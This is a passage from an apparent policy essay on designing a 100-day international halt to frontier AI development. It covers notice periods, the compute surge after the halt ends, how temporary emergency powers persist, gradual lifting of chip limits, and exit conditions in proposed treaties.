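Four months' notice is too long for a 100-day protocol, because a country that gave notice on the first day would still be waiting when the protocol expired. The scenario behind the four-month figure, in which an outsider builds a data centre, also matters less because an outsider could barely build one in 100 days. The more urgent danger is that a rival reconnects chips it already has, which might take days or weeks. The illustrative protocol's 14-day notice period suits that danger better. It is also closer to Finke's ratio of notice to duration, since four months out of five years is equivalent to about a week out of 100 days.

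### A surge when the halt ends

If AI companies expect a 100-day halt to end on time, they can use it to prepare to resume work on day 101, just as the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear testing before it ended the test moratorium in 1961. Finke adds that a known end date gives companies a date on which to focus their lobbying.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast AI could advance after a long deal ends. Plan A slows software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and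 less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also use published algorithms that regulators had banned.

Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Forethought doubts that either country would do this, because it would lose its own data centres in return, along with much of its economy. Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that failed, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. The drawback is that better software may be harder to understand and easier to steal.

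This problem is much smaller for a short halt. If computing power grew by 35% in 100 days, the same rule would make an intelligence explosion about 23% faster, so one that would have taken a year would take roughly ten months.

Catching up quickly after a pause could even reduce risk under some assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that goes from automating its coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and so spends less time with each dangerous model in operation. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because the laboratory spends it with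 a more dangerous model.

This benefit depends on the assumption that a given advance in capability is equally risky at any speed. Gan acknowledges that the surge could make things worse if haste leads researchers to miss warning signs.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria on technology into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 pause on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The second includes the bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

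The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed two years before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The pauses on virus experiments and recombinant DNA research ended because someone had worked out rules for restarting the work. The virus pause lasted more than three years, until the US government adopted a process for reviewing such research. Recombinant DNA research resumed after scientists agreed in 1975 on safeguards matched to the danger of each experiment.

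Government powers can outlast a crisis even if the halt itself ends. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force in the United States, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents usually renew them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years after the hostages came home in January 1981. In 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force, most of them supporting sanctions.

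Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden signed its resolution, three years after the emergency began and a month before he planned to end it himself.

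Export controls are the closest parallel to AI. The statute behind them expired in August 2001, and George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep them in force. That emergency remained their main legal basis until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

The parts of an AI protocol would also end at different times. The joint statement might lapse on day 100, while an emergency declared under IEEPA would last a year and a section 708 agreement up to five years. A president could keep control over imported chips and foreign customers after China had dropped its limits. Officials might then use those powers for something else, such as pressuring a company that refused a military contract.

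### Expiry dates, votes and gradual release

An expiry date in a presidential order offers limited protection because the president can extend it. An expiry date in a statute is stronger because the power lapses unless Congress votes to keep it, and the president cannot veto a failure to vote. In 2019 some senators proposed applying this rule to all national emergencies, which would have ended after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

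Congress may still keep extending a temporary power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records, passed in 2001 with an expiry date, but Congress renewed it until March 2020. The deadlines had some effect. When one came up in 2015, Congress ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.

But expiry dates weaken the deal with China. As the earlier game-theory example showed, a known end can give both countries a reason to cheat from the start. As a compromise, the international limits could continue until either side gave notice, while the American powers expired after six months unless Congress renewed them. China would still be unsure how Congress would vote, and its own legislature would be unlikely to force a similar review.

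Raising the limit gradually is a better answer to the surge. If the illustrative protocol's limit of 1,000 connected chips doubled every 30 days after day 100, it would reach 10,000 about 100 days later. Inspectors could check the cables at each step, and a snapback clause like the one in the Iran deal could restore the previous limit after a serious incident. Both governments would have to agree on the schedule at the start, because on day 100 each would want to move faster than the other.

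Another option, suggested by Gan's model, is for a laboratory to resume at its original pace after a pause. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a 12-month pause the laboratory could keep to that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. After a 100-day pause, it would need about a third. The rest could go to safety research or customers. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research followed by this slower restart cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, which nobody has measured. To enforce the rule, evaluators would need to see how a laboratory divided its computing power.

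### Does an agreement need an exit plan at the start?

Supporters of Plan A object that MIRI's draft treaty lacks a good exit plan. They argue that its restrictions on AI research would also slow the safety research that has to succeed before the halt can end. They would rather keep developing AI slowly under strict controls, so that researchers have more capable models to study and use as assistants.

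Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions in their draft. These include years of successes in alignment research, an expert consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open. Because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, they want an agreement that could last for decades but that leaders could end sooner. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

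Defenders of the draft add that its governing body could approve new development once researchers had made a convincing case that it was safe. They think anything more specific would be guesswork today. But Finke warns of possible problems with the proposed conditions: countries might never manage to set up a global project, and if the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the restrictions in place by refusing.

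*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, so a halt will need "some other off-ramp". According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic and thinks even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade. If so, a shutdown is unlikely to last long enough for a plan that needs several decades of safety research.

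Plan A has a similar gap. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that countries make agreements precisely to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even an agreement without one would improve on the current race.

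*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* proposes a three-month interim deal but does not settle what would end the pacing or who would approve ending it. It warns that people who gain from resuming development, or from never resuming it, could gain control of that decision.

A 100-day protocol needs a rule for what happens on day 101 if the governments have agreed on nothing. It can omit a full test of when superintelligence would be safe, because nobody could write one in two weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT I limits after they expired, but AI companies with new chips and finished plans would have much less reason to wait. A short automatic extension, perhaps 30 days, which either government could refuse, would at least prevent the race from restarting just because negotiations ran slightly past the deadline.
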